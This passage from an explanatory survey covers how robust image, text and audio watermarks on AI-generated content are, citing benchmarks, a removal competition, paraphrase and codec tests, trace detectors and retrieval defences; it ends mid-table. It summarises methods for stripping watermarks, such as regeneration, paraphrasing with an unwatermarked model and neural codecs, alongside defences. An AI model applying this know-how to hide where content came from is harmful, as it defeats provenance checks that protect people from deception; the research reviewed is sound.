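StegaStamp was the most robust mark overall, but An and colleagues note that it can leave visible flaws. They also saw this trade-off in their internal tests of Stable Signature, where training the message reader on blurred and rotated pictures made the mark more robust to those changes but slightly reduced image quality.

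The three marks have almost the same average detection rates over the eight single distortions, at 77% for Tree-Ring, 78% for Stable Signature and 79% for StegaStamp. But Stable Signature always failed after blur and almost always survived cropping, while Tree-Ring survived cropping only a third of the time.

The ranking of attacks can also mislead. Regeneration by a diffusion model ranks first against StegaStamp because it lowers detection to 95% with little loss of quality, but it did not lower detection to 70% at any tested strength. Rotation ranks only fifth, though it left an average of 36% of marks detectable. An attacker who needs one particular picture to pass would care more about rotation's lower detection rate.

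An and colleagues also tested whether the watermarks could still identify which of 100 or a million users had made an image. Identification became less reliable with more users, especially after changes that already made detection difficult. The entropy limits predict this, since identifying one user takes about 20 bits among a million users and about seven among 100.

### The 2024 competition

A fixed list of changes can include only attacks that the testers have thought of. To see what attacks other people would try, many of the same researchers ran a competition called "Erasing the Invisible" at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference. In total, 298 teams made 2,722 submissions (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025, *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*).

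The Erasing the Invisible competition had two tracks. Teams in the black-box track received only watermarked images, while those in the beige-box track were also told which kind of watermark each image carried. Teams submitted altered images, and the organisers combined watermark removal and image quality into one score, according to the competition's *Getting Started*. The rules on the competition website, Erasing the Invisible (2024), said that human judges would choose the winners so that nobody could win by exploiting the quality metrics.

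On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the images while keeping visual quality high. That is much worse than the benchmark's list of changes would suggest, at least for a watermark as robust as StegaStamp. A security test should measure what capable attackers can do, even though the top five of hundreds of teams don't represent typical users. The teams had about seven weeks and competed for $7,000 in total prizes.

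The organisers also gave teams feedback during the competition, and each team made about nine submissions on average. The feedback was probably less useful than a detector that gives a result for every picture, but it still let teams discard ideas that didn't work. Someone who wants to pass off one picture gets no such feedback unless the provider offers a public detector.

### What limits robustness

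Benchmarks show which marks fail, but not why. In *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, Bistroń and Piotrowski (2026) studied marks that hide part of the message in each square block of a picture. They trained one neural network to embed the message and another to read it, without showing either any edited pictures. They then applied ordinary edits to 1,000 pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. The table gives the share of bits that the second network got wrong, where 50% is no better than guessing.

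| Message bits | Block width (pixels) | No edit | Rotated by 10° | Cropped to 80% | JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 0.01% | 22.1% | 18.3% | 28.8% |
| 256 | 16 | 0.01% | 44.0% | 37.3% | 40.1% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 0.01% | 49.1% | 46.1% | 47.9% |
| 16,384 | 2 | 0.06% | 50.0% | 49.9% | 49.4% |

The first limit is synchronisation. The watermark reader looks for each bit at a fixed position, and rotation or cropping moves the bits. Rotating a picture by 10 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 17 pixels. That is roughly half the width of a 32-pixel block, but almost nine times the width of a two-pixel block.

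This kind of failure has little to do with how much the edit changes the pixels. Halving the brightness and cropping away half the picture produce almost the same squared error, but halving the brightness left almost no wrong bits in the 64-bit message, while cropping left 49% of them wrong. Training the reader on pictures that included 5-degree rotations lowered its error rate after such a rotation only from 2.1% to 1.8%. Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that a reader needs a way to realign the picture first.

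Like displacement, mild blur can destroy a message without much visible change. It leaves every block in place but still produced almost 50% errors at every message length.

Compression is the second limit. Bistroń and Piotrowski kept the embedding network fixed and trained new watermark readers on images that had gone through a real codec. The new readers did worse than the original at the same compression settings they were trained on. For JPEG at quality 75, the error rate rose from 28.8% to 39.5%. The same procedure worked well for blur and salt-and-pepper noise, so the readers were able to learn.

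They explain the failure by saying that the codec had removed the information before it reached the reader. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original reader recovered more of the message from the same compressed pictures. Training on compression evidently made the new readers worse at using the information that was left. They also cite Video Seal, a video watermark that did become more accurate when its reader was retrained on compressed video, after the embedder and reader had been trained together on distorted content. The safer conclusion is that the embedder has to allow for compression too.

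The last limit is the usable range of embedding strength. A provider can strengthen the pattern by multiplying it by a constant, but too large a constant pushes pixel values past black or white, and the excess is lost. With 64 bits, the reader's error rate on unedited pictures was at most 0.1% at 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the trained strength, but with 16,384 bits only the trained strength worked. The provider could then no longer trade quality for robustness.

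Even where this trade is possible, it may not gain much. For a 64-bit message, raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the squared error of the mark by 2.25 and lowers the share of wrong bits after JPEG compression from 28.8% to 24.6%. If the detector knows which message to look for and counts matching bits, the average score rises from z = 3.4 to about 4.1, since 32 bits would match by chance on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A typical picture would then pass a threshold of 4, but roughly half of the pictures would still fall below it.

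Bistroń and Piotrowski used one family of networks and left out regeneration attacks. Their figures also depend on how far an edit moves a block relative to the block's size, so a 10-degree rotation would do the same damage to a larger image only if the blocks were proportionally larger.

### Removal leaves traces

An attacker who removes a watermark usually wants the image to pass as an ordinary one. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) show that removing the mark and passing as ordinary are different goals. They examined six removal methods and trained a separate neural network to recognise the output of each. The target was the image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song, although for one method they relied on images and a success rate published by its developers.

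Removal success ranged from 1.1% to 100%, but at a false positive rate of about 1%, the trace detectors caught at least 99% of every method's output, including the least successful method's.

Goonatilake and Ateniese then tested five of the methods on 150 watermarked images each. They counted how many outputs evaded the watermark detector, stayed close to the original and evaded the trace detector.

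| Type of removal | Mark undetected | Close to original | Trace undetected | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising the pixels directly | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Regeneration with added guidance | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple regeneration | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing the estimated latent | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk, one patch at a time | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 passed all three tests. The random walk in the last row is the attack from *Watermarks in the Sand*. Its output depends on the attacker's editing model and judge, so it can differ statistically from ordinary pictures. A trace detector looks for that difference, much as a style detector looks for patterns typical of a language model's writing.

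Goonatilake and Ateniese checked whether the detectors had picked up something irrelevant, such as the file format. File size alone separated clean pictures from the output of one method with an AUROC of 0.765. When they saved every picture in an uncompressed format, which made all the files the same size, the trace detector's AUROC stayed at 0.9998. They also passed clean pictures through light versions of the same generative processing, which triggered the detectors between 0.4% and 4% of the time. Because this processing was lighter than the real attacks, the test can't show which stage leaves the trace, and stronger legitimate editing with AI might trigger the detectors more often.

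A trace of watermark removal shows that a picture has gone through a certain process, which is weaker evidence than a watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese ran the removal methods on photographs and artworks as well as AI images, and the detectors learned to flag all three. When removal is rare, most flagged pictures will also be false positives. If a platform checks a million pictures and 100 of them have had a mark removed, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate will flag about 99 of the 100 and about 10,000 ordinary pictures.

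The method also has to be known in advance, since each detector was trained on thousands of examples of its output. Ordinary recompression weakens the detectors. After the strongest JPEG compression in the study, a detector for the pixel-optimising method caught 74.5% of its output at a 1% false-positive rate and only about 28% at 0.1%. In another test, Goonatilake and Ateniese altered one method's output to fool a particular trace detector. This worked for 99.97% of the pictures, but a newly trained detector separated the altered pictures from clean ones perfectly.

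Under idealised assumptions, an attacker can provably remove a watermark without a trace by keeping the content of the picture and redrawing all the remaining detail exactly as it would vary in clean pictures. Current methods fall well short of this, but better image generators bring it closer.

### What the quality scores miss

The quality scores in these tests only roughly approximate human judgement. In the WAVES results, rotation has an average quality loss of 0.64, twice that of regeneration by a diffusion model, yet a slight rotation hardly bothers anyone. Rotation moves almost every pixel, which lowers scores that compare pictures pixel by pixel. Regeneration keeps objects in place and changes small details, so it does well on the same scores even if it garbles a face or the writing on a sign.

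An and colleagues found that their eight metrics ranked the attacks similarly, which is some reason to combine them. But the combined scale is relative to the benchmark, so a score of 0.3 reflects a picture's position among all the altered pictures, not whether a person would notice the damage. Adding several very destructive attacks would make every other attack look gentler. The scale also measures only the damage from the attack, so a watermark that visibly spoils the picture from the start is not penalised, which favours StegaStamp.

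Results can also depend heavily on where a fixed cut-off is set. Goonatilake and Ateniese counted a picture as close to the original if its score on LPIPS, which compares neural network features, was at most 0.35. They describe this as a budget for their evaluation, not a general limit on what people perceive. In a separate sample of 100 pictures from the random walk, 47 passed and the median score was 0.357, so a slightly looser limit would have passed more than half. Their main finding would not change, because nearly all the pictures failed on traces anyway.

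Human judges can catch flaws that the metrics miss, but they can look at only a few pictures. If a jury compares 20 altered pictures with their originals and finds no loss of quality, the true share of damaged pictures could still be as high as 14%. Juries also need to see both versions to judge fidelity, while someone who sees the picture online has only one version and can judge only whether it looks real.

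Finally, the pictures were small. Goonatilake and Ateniese used 512 by 512 pixels. An equally faint mark is easier to detect in a larger picture, so tests on small ones may make marks look more fragile than they are at full size. The generators were also old, which may make marks look more robust than they are now. Two of Goonatilake and Ateniese's six methods worked only on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a generator from 2022. An and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers an older diffusion model than the one that had made the pictures, and an attacker in 2026 can use far better models to restore detail after removing a mark.

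## Paraphrasing and editing tests on text watermarks

Most text watermarks are patterns in word choice, and paraphrasing weakens them by replacing marked words with words that another model or a person chose without the key. It is the text equivalent of regenerating an image. A language model can paraphrase a text in seconds, and people do this for ordinary reasons, such as making a draft shorter or more formal, as well as to hide where a text came from.

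### Why some of the mark survives

In the green-list scheme, a word keeps its colour only if the word before it is also unchanged, so the mark persists in runs of unchanged text. Few paraphrases break up every run, because names, technical terms and stock phrases tend to stay the same. A long word can also preserve some evidence by itself, since it may consist of several tokens.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* gives a formula for how much text a detector needs to make use of these remnants. If a fraction g of the vocabulary is green and the share of green tokens in the reworded text is g(1 + ε), the average z-score reaches a threshold z after

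T = z² (1 − g) / (g ε²)

tokens. The table applies this to a marked text with 65% green words, where chance would give 50%, and a threshold of 4.

| Surplus of green words left | Green words | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | about 180 |
| Half | 57.5% | about 710 |
| A quarter | 53.75% | about 2,800 |
| A tenth | 51.5% | about 18,000 |

Only about half of the texts pass the threshold at these lengths, so reliable detection requires longer texts. Extra length doesn't help if a rewrite leaves no surplus at all. The phrases that survive are often the hardest to word differently. The model had little choice in wording them, so they probably carry less of the watermark than an average phrase.

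### The first tests, in 2023

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a paraphrasing model on different English translations of the same foreign novels. GPT2-XL, a small model, wrote 300-token continuations of Wikipedia passages with the green-list watermark, and the paraphrasing model reworded them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the watermark detector caught every text before rewording, 97.1% after the lightest rewording and 57.2% after the heaviest, which also reordered the content. The detection rate of DetectGPT, a style detector, fell from 70.3% to 4.6%.

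To check whether the paraphrases preserved meaning, the researchers used P-SP, a model that scores how similar two passages are. Two human translations of the same paragraph average 0.76, and two unrelated paragraphs from one book average 0.09. About 94% of the heaviest paraphrases scored higher than a typical pair of human translations.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports tests in which GPT-3.5 and the same paraphrasing model reworded marked text from LLaMA 7B, an open model. The detector's AUROC stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600. As in the image tests, a high AUROC can accompany a low detection rate. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can catch only about 30% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. GPT-3.5 also tended to summarise, cutting 600 tokens to about 300, which leaves the detector less text to analyse.

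In the same study, 14 graduate students rewrote marked answers to remove the mark while keeping the length and meaning, with gift certificates for the best. They removed more of the mark than either model did, but the detector still needed only about 800 tokens on average to find it at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By the formula above, such a text has about 32% green tokens, compared with 25% by chance. A typical school essay is long enough for detection, but a typical product review or email isn't.

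### Ten marks in one benchmark

The early studies each tested the green-list mark under their own conditions. In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ten marks against the same set of changes, using three models and five kinds of text. Their 2025 revision includes SynthID-Text, the text version of Google's watermark. The table shows their main results for conclusions that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote for academic papers. Each figure is the share of marked texts that the detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

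| Mark | No change | Typos | Synonyms | Marked text only a quarter of document | 20% of wording paraphrased | 40% paraphrased | Into French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.3% | 22.2% | 88.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 32.1% | 91.9% | 82.9% | 65.4% | 49.8% | 23.2% |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 71.4% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| Keyed sampling, seeded by preceding words | 99.6% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.6% | 64.0% | 56.0% | 66.7% |
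| Keyed sampling, seeded by position | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 93.2% | 90.5% | 73.8% | 97.8% |
| SIR | 97.8% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

A text watermark usually remains detectable after light edits, but often not after the text is translated into another language and back. Typos are the exception among light edits. A misspelled word breaks into different tokens, which changes the colour of that word and the words after it. But readers notice typos, so adding them is a poor way to remove a watermark without harming the text.

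Paraphrasing does the most damage to watermarks that depend on the preceding words. Unigram avoids this dependence by using a single green list for the whole text. However, outsiders can work out a fixed list more easily, and a text that happens to favour the listed words always gets a high score.

Liang and colleagues conclude that robustness and fidelity trade off against each other. The two keyed-sampling watermarks were among the most robust, but their output differed more from unmarked text, as measured by P-SP and by MAUVE, which compares whole sets of texts. Unigram was an exception, doing well on both robustness and fidelity. A low P-SP score doesn't necessarily mean worse quality, because P-SP compares marked and unmarked answers to the same prompt, and a different answer can be equally good.

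The results depend heavily on the set-up. In another of their experiments, paraphrasing 40% of the wording left 85.8% of green-list texts detectable, compared with 48.5% in the table. When they asked ChatGPT to reword 100 detected texts for each mark, a single rewrite reduced detection to below 30% for every mark. The ChatGPT test falls outside their threat model because, like Kirchenbauer and colleagues, they assume that the attacker's model is weaker than the provider's, which was a fair assumption when strong models were scarce.

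### Newer tests of editing, paraphrase and translation

Tests from the past year confirm the gap between light edits and full rewrites. *ByteMark* (2026) randomly deleted 15% of the words from web-style texts by three models, or inserted 15% random tokens. AUROC stayed above 0.95 for the green list, SynthID, a keyed-sampling mark called EXP and the paper's own mark, though the detection rate at a fixed threshold may be lower.

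*TTMark* (2026) used a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. GPT-5 mini reworded 30% of each passage, or translated that part into another language and back. Marking pairs of tokens instead of single ones raised the detection rate by 12 to 19 percentage points for three existing watermarks, including SynthID-Text. On summarisation and translation tasks, scores that compare the output with reference texts hardly changed.

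With full paraphrase, *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) found much larger losses. It proposes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. After Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, paraphrased the texts, the detector caught 34.9% of those from one marked model and 57.0% from another, with at most 1.1% false positives. The paraphrases averaged 0.63 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts and gives unrelated texts 0 and identical ones 1, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. BERTScore measures how close a paraphrase is to the original, not whether it is as well written.

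*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* used GPT-5 mini to paraphrase texts from LLaDA-8B and a smaller model to translate them into Chinese and back. Both changes weakened detection, but it recovered with longer texts.

One-way translation is even harder for a watermark to survive because none of the original words remain. *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested four marks on 500 texts each in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. Every mark was vulnerable to at least one method involving translation. The researchers point out that a user can remove a mark unintentionally by asking a question in one language and translating the answer into another. In GPT-4o mini's ratings, the marks themselves harmed coherence more than any other quality in every language.

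Many of these tests start from a mark that is stronger than it would be in everyday use. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested six marks on unedited texts of 100 to 200 tokens, in eleven languages and from three model families. With one threshold for all languages, the detector caught an average of at least 96% of green-list texts from base models, which simply continue a passage, but only 39% to 69% of those from versions trained to follow instructions. For SynthID, the figure was higher, at 60% to 94%. The prompts also differed between the two conditions, but an assistant model usually has fewer plausible next words, which would explain a weaker mark. A paraphrase test on base models is therefore a poor guide to results on a chatbot's answers.

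The measures of quality are another weakness. Most of these studies use automatic scores of how closely a paraphrase matches the original in meaning. *MarkTune* (2025) used perplexity instead and found that deleting or swapping individual words damaged a text much more than paraphrasing it. None of these measures shows whether a reworded essay would get the same grade. When Harel-Canada and colleagues had people read edited texts, the readers often preferred the originals, so automatic scores may miss some of the damage.

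### Marks tied to meaning

If paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning, a provider could put the mark in the meaning. *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early attempt, SIR, which derives the green list from the meaning of the preceding text. Rewording that text then leaves the list roughly the same. But the paraphrase may also replace the next word with one that isn't green, which would help explain SIR's poor results in the benchmark by Liang and colleagues.

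*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) therefore also gives words with similar meanings similar signals, so that swapping one synonym for another preserves the evidence. XSIR, one of the marks that Al Ghanim and colleagues tested, does the same for equivalent words in different languages. But if "gray" and "overcast" are both green, choosing between them no longer provides evidence of the watermark, so the generator has to steer towards a different meaning.

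Other marks work on whole sentences. In SemStamp, a model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The key divides the space of possible embeddings into regions, and the previous sentence determines which ones are allowed. The generator drafts a sentence, checks its region and drafts another if the region isn't allowed. *SimMark* (2025) uses the same draft-and-check method, but it checks how similar each sentence is to the one before.

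If a quarter of the regions are allowed, the generator needs an average of four drafts per sentence, or about four times the usual computation. Each sentence supplies only one piece of evidence, and a 200-word text has about 12 sentences. The chance that all 12 sentences of an unmarked text land in allowed regions is about 6 in 100 million. If a paraphrase moves three sentences out of their regions, the chance that an unmarked text scores at least as well rises to about 4 in 10,000, more than ten times the strict limit of 3 in 100,000.

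Paraphrasers also merge, split and reorder sentences, which breaks marks that depend on the previous sentence. *AliMark* (2026) tries several ways of realigning the text and keeps the highest z-score, so each extra attempt calls for a stricter threshold. *PMark* (2025), a distortion-free mark, applies several constraints to each sentence to get more evidence. After GPT-3.5 reworded whole paragraphs from two small models, the stronger version of PMark still detected over 75% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, while most other marks nearly failed.

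The newest design, in *SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026), adds a small signal to each sentence's embedding and sums the signal over the document, so reordering the sentences does not change the score. Gumma and colleagues also derive limits on how much inserting or deleting sentences can change it. In their tests on three models, the design outperformed 12 recent watermarks.

Like any watermark embedded in a text's meaning, these methods all need a prompt that allows for varied content and an embedding model that reliably recognises paraphrases.

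### Robust marks and altered text

Robustness has a second drawback, unrelated to the quality of the original output. A watermark that survives edits also survives edits that insert false statements. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu et al., 2024) tested how much a person could change a marked text before the detector stopped attributing it to the provider. The tests used 500 prompts, two open models and three watermarks, with texts of up to 200 tokens, or 70 for the third watermark.

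Pang and colleagues had another model change a few words in each watermarked text to make it false. For the green-list mark on Llama 2 7B, 94.17% of the altered texts still scored above the usual detection threshold of z = 4. The researchers read 100 of them and found that 92 were fluent but now wrong or opposite in meaning. One altered biography says that Alan Turing was born in 1950 and worked on musicology, and its z-score is still 5.98.

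In the other experiment, they inserted offensive words at random. The median text could still be attributed to the provider after additions of more than 20% of its length, or about 40 tokens in 200. An automatic moderation model gave the original texts an average score of about 0.01 and the altered ones a median score above 0.8. More robust marks allowed more of these insertions before attribution failed.

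A detector that tolerates edits will still detect a watermark after someone inserts a "not" that reverses a claim. Watermarks tied to meaning have the same problem, because one false sentence among twelve barely changes the total score. A detected watermark is therefore evidence that a model wrote much of the text, but not that it wrote any particular sentence.

Pang and colleagues recommend adding a fragile mark, based on a digital signature, that breaks after any edit. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) also pairs a robust mark with one that reveals tampering. If the robust mark is present and the fragile one is broken, the text probably came from the provider and somebody changed it later. But people edit most drafts before using them, so a broken fragile mark will usually be the result of an innocent correction.

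A forger can also learn a watermark's pattern from a large sample and imitate it in a new text, which can damage the provider's reputation. Rotating keys makes forgery harder but the watermark easier to remove. Pang (2024), summarizing the same research in *No free lunch in LLM watermarking*, reports that forgeries succeeded 91% of the time when the provider used one key and 13% when it rotated three. With more than seven keys, however, people could average out the marks by repeating their requests and avoid detection over 97% of the time.

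### Retrieval from stored outputs

A provider can store its outputs and check whether it generated a text by searching them for a close match, without altering the outputs. Krishna and colleagues proposed this defence against their own paraphraser and tested it on a store of 15 million outputs. At a false positive rate of 1%, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of old novels and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. In a separate comparison on answers to questions, it found 97.8% of the most heavily reworded texts, while the green-list detector found 55.8%.

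A search based mostly on shared words worked better than one based on P-SP. Retrieval can succeed where a watermark fails because an edited text can often still be traced to its original after the watermark is gone, as Harel-Canada and colleagues found.

Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing ChatGPT's output would take about 5 terabytes a month in 2023, based on two billion visits and 500 tokens per visit. Searching a month's output would take about 130 seconds on a laptop-class processor. Storing a hundred times as much text would still be a modest expense for a large provider.

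Accuracy is a harder problem at that scale. As the store grew from one million to 15 million outputs, detection of the Wikipedia paraphrases fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. If an unrelated human text had a one in a billion chance of resembling any given stored output, the false positive rate would be about 1.5% with 15 million outputs, but with ten billion, almost every text would match something. The provider would then have to require much closer matches, and so would probably miss more paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues suggest letting users narrow the search to a period, such as the weeks in which students were writing an assignment.

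Retrieval also has trouble with short texts and mixed documents. It found fewer than 25% of paraphrases with only 20 tokens to search with, and needed about 50 to work well. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* found that retrieval matched or beat the watermark on paraphrased text, but did worse when a generated passage sat inside a longer human document. The human text dilutes the resemblance, while a watermark detector can search for the highest-scoring stretch. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey, describes a test in which five successive paraphrases cut retrieval's accuracy by 75%. It adds that nobody knows whether those texts kept their original meaning.

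The main objection to retrieval is privacy, since a detection service can reveal whether a text appears in users' stored conversations. Krishna and colleagues would limit access to trusted users such as teachers, return only a yes or no, and restrict the number of searches. These limits conflict with the EU Code's requirement for public detection. Retrieval also can't cover open models that people run on their own computers, and each provider can search only its own store. Some matches will also wrongly identify human writing as AI-generated. A model that recites the Gettysburg Address adds Lincoln's words to the store, and a student who asks a chatbot to correct an essay's spelling adds a near copy of that essay.

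### The case that text marks will always be easy to remove

In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that text is too compressed to hide anything well, because people notice every change to a sentence, whereas a picture has noise that nobody sees. A fairly weak model without a watermark can remove the watermark by rewording the text. He adds that public detectors let people keep adjusting a text until it tests negative.

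Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) argue in *Watermarks Without Verification* that research contradicts both of the critics' claims about text watermarks, that they are easy to remove and that they are impossible to escape. A full rewrite removes the watermark, but light editing mostly doesn't. Google and Anthropic describe similar limits for their own watermarks.

The two sides disagree mainly about what follows from the facts. Goedecke is right that a determined person can easily remove a text mark, and the paraphrase tests support this. His claim that people notice any change to a sentence is too strong, because a reader who sees "gray" has no way to know that the model might have written "overcast". A mark that is easy to remove can still be useful, because someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report and corrects a few words will usually leave the mark in place, and many people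 have no reason to do more.

Paraphrasing a text with a second model removes only the first model's watermark. If the second model has its own watermark, the new text carries that one, so an attacker needs an unwatermarked paraphraser, as Krishna and colleagues note. As more providers adopt watermarks, attackers increasingly need to run an open model privately. *WoE Wrote It?* paraphrased with a small open model from 2024, and about two thirds of the texts generated by one of the two watermarked models then escaped detection.

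## Codec and regeneration tests on audio and video watermarks

A text watermark usually stays intact until someone rewords the text, but nearly every audio or video upload passes through a codec that alters the signal. Ordinary codecs such as MP3 and H.264 store a close approximation of the signal. A neural audio codec keeps much less. Its encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, finds the nearest entries in a fixed codebook and sends only their positions. The decoder then generates a new waveform from those entries. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, explain that this rounding can erase a faint watermark, because the marked and unmarked numbers may have the same nearest entry.

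People trim, speed up and stretch recordings, which can misalign a watermark detector just as cropping or rotating an image can.

### Speech and music after ordinary and neural codecs

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested three watermarks on 40,000 short speech clips in *AudioMarkBench*. AudioSeal adds a faint learned pattern to the waveform. Timbre and WavMark change the spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. They measured quality with ViSQOL, an automatic 1-to-5 score of how similar a clip sounds to its reference, and counted 3 or more as good. The marks withstood stretching, echo and filtering. Two neural codecs, EnCodec and SoundStream, caused very high miss rates while the audio still scored as good, and so did Opus, an ordinary codec common in internet calls. For all three marks, noise caused more misses in women's voices than in men's.

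In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tested five watermarks on 200 five-second clips of professionally recorded speech. The table gives the share of watermarked clips that each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate. The quality column is an automatic estimate of how good the speech sounds, from 1 to 5.

| Processing | Quality | Timbre | WavMark | AudioSeal | MaskMark | Collaborative |
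|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 4.54 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Opus | 4.80 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbit/s | 4.79 | 68% | 0% | 100% | 15% | 26% |
| DAC, 8 kbit/s | 4.77 | 92% | 0% | 100% | 22% | 69% |
| FACodec, 4.8 kbit/s | 4.79 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 44% |
| TiCodec, 3 kbit/s | 4.66 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 41% |
| Voice resynthesis (HiFi-GAN) | 4.71 | 80% | 0% | 3% | 38% | 54% |
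| Voice resynthesis (BigVGAN2) | 4.82 | 100% | 0% | 47% | 100% | 81% |
| Neural denoiser, mildest test | 4.75 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 1% |

The two studies disagree about Opus, probably because they set thresholds differently. Liu and colleagues chose one threshold per mark on unaltered clips. O'Reilly and colleagues chose a new one for each kind of processing, which favors the detector because the processing is unknown in real use. Their high detection rates are therefore optimistic, and their near-zero rates are stronger evidence that the marks fail. Each threshold also depends on about two of only 200 unmarked clips, so small differences in the table mean little.

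Voice resynthesis uses a vocoder, a network that rebuilds a waveform from a spectrogram. Timbre and MaskMark, which put their marks in the spectrogram, often survived it, while AudioSeal mostly didn't. This would make sense because the vocoder preserves most of what the spectrogram shows. But WavMark also works on the spectrogram and never survived, so putting a mark there isn't enough.

Results for music and environmental sounds are much like those for speech. *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested four marks against 20 kinds of distortion, and five expert listeners judged which strengths of distortion were audible but still acceptable. At those strengths, Timbre's detector read the entire hidden message correctly in 92% of clips after MP3 and at least 97% after two other ordinary codecs, but in none after EnCodec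 or DAC. AudioSeal's detector did so in 65% of clips after EnCodec and none after DAC. Timbre was the most robust of the four marks overall but had the lowest sound quality, at 4.59 out of 5 compared with 4.91 or more for the others.

AudioSeal scored 100% after DAC in one study and zero in another because the studies used different tests. O'Reilly and colleagues used a part of its detector that only reports whether a mark is present, while Özer and colleagues required all 16 message bits to be recovered. A damaged mark can still show that a recording came from an AI system even when it can no longer identify the user.

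Newer watermarks handle ordinary compression well. *StreamMark* (2026) reports recovering over 99.8% of its message after Opus compression and 87% after very heavy MP3 compression, with a PESQ speech-quality score of 4.2 out of about 4.5. The watermark is semi-fragile, designed to survive ordinary conversions but break when somebody manipulates the voice.

All these detectors look for a specific mark, but a platform checking an upload often doesn't know which mark it might carry. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang et al., 2026) tests detectors that aren't tied to one mark, using a much larger benchmark with ten marks and speech in 25 languages. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar marks and about 0.63 on unfamiliar marks in unfamiliar languages or accents. Noise, time stretching and EnCodec lowered the second figure to about 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A platform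 would therefore need each provider's own detector.

### Cuts and changes of speed

Repeating a watermark protects it against trimming. Timbre puts the same pattern in every short slice of a recording, so a detector can find it in any slice. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) tested detection after removing 95% of each recording. The Timbre detector still found almost every mark, while WavMark's found fewer than 3%.

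Speed changes are harder for a watermark to survive because faster playback raises every frequency. In O'Reilly and colleagues' test, small speed changes cut Timbre's detection rate to 27% and AudioSeal's to 15%. When they stretched the recordings without changing the pitch, Timbre's detector again found the watermark in every clip.

A watermark can fail even when the audio sounds unchanged. Reversing a recording's polarity turns every peak of the waveform into a trough, which normally sounds identical. Özer and colleagues found that AudioSeal's detector never read a complete message from reversed recordings. Retraining the watermark on such recordings raised the share of messages read in full from zero to 72%, so the weakness came largely from a gap in its training.

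### Training a mark against a codec

Designers train a watermark by damaging marked recordings and teaching the detector to recover the message from them. Özer and colleagues retrained AudioSeal and SilentCipher this way, with the neural codecs EnCodec and DAC among the distortions. After retraining, AudioSeal's detector read 79% of messages in full after EnCodec, up from 65%, but still read none in full after DAC. SilentCipher's rate rose from 14% to 85% after MP3 but reached only 6% after EnCodec. Özer and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with neural codecs is fundamental.

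Hu and colleagues instead hid 32 bits in the internal representation of a codec-like network and varied how much EnCodec appeared in training. With the most exposure, the share of bits that the detector read correctly after EnCodec rose from 78.8% to 97.1%, while PESQ fell from 3.73 to 3.43. A detector that requires 28 matching bits out of 32 wrongly flags about 1 unmarked recording in 100,000. The extra training raised a typical clip from 25 correct bits to 31, enough to pass that threshold.

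As with the watermark by Brulec and colleagues, some of the quality loss comes from reconstructing the sound, so *NeuMark* also compares marked speech with an unmarked reconstruction by the same codec. A version trained to match the original recording had to repair the codec's damage as well as embed the message, and it altered the sound more.

Chernin and Fetaya started from Timbre and added four components one at a time. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, at a detection threshold that gives 1% false positives on unaltered speech. Only FACodec appeared in training.

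| Version | PESQ | FACodec | EnCodec | TiCodec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 4.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
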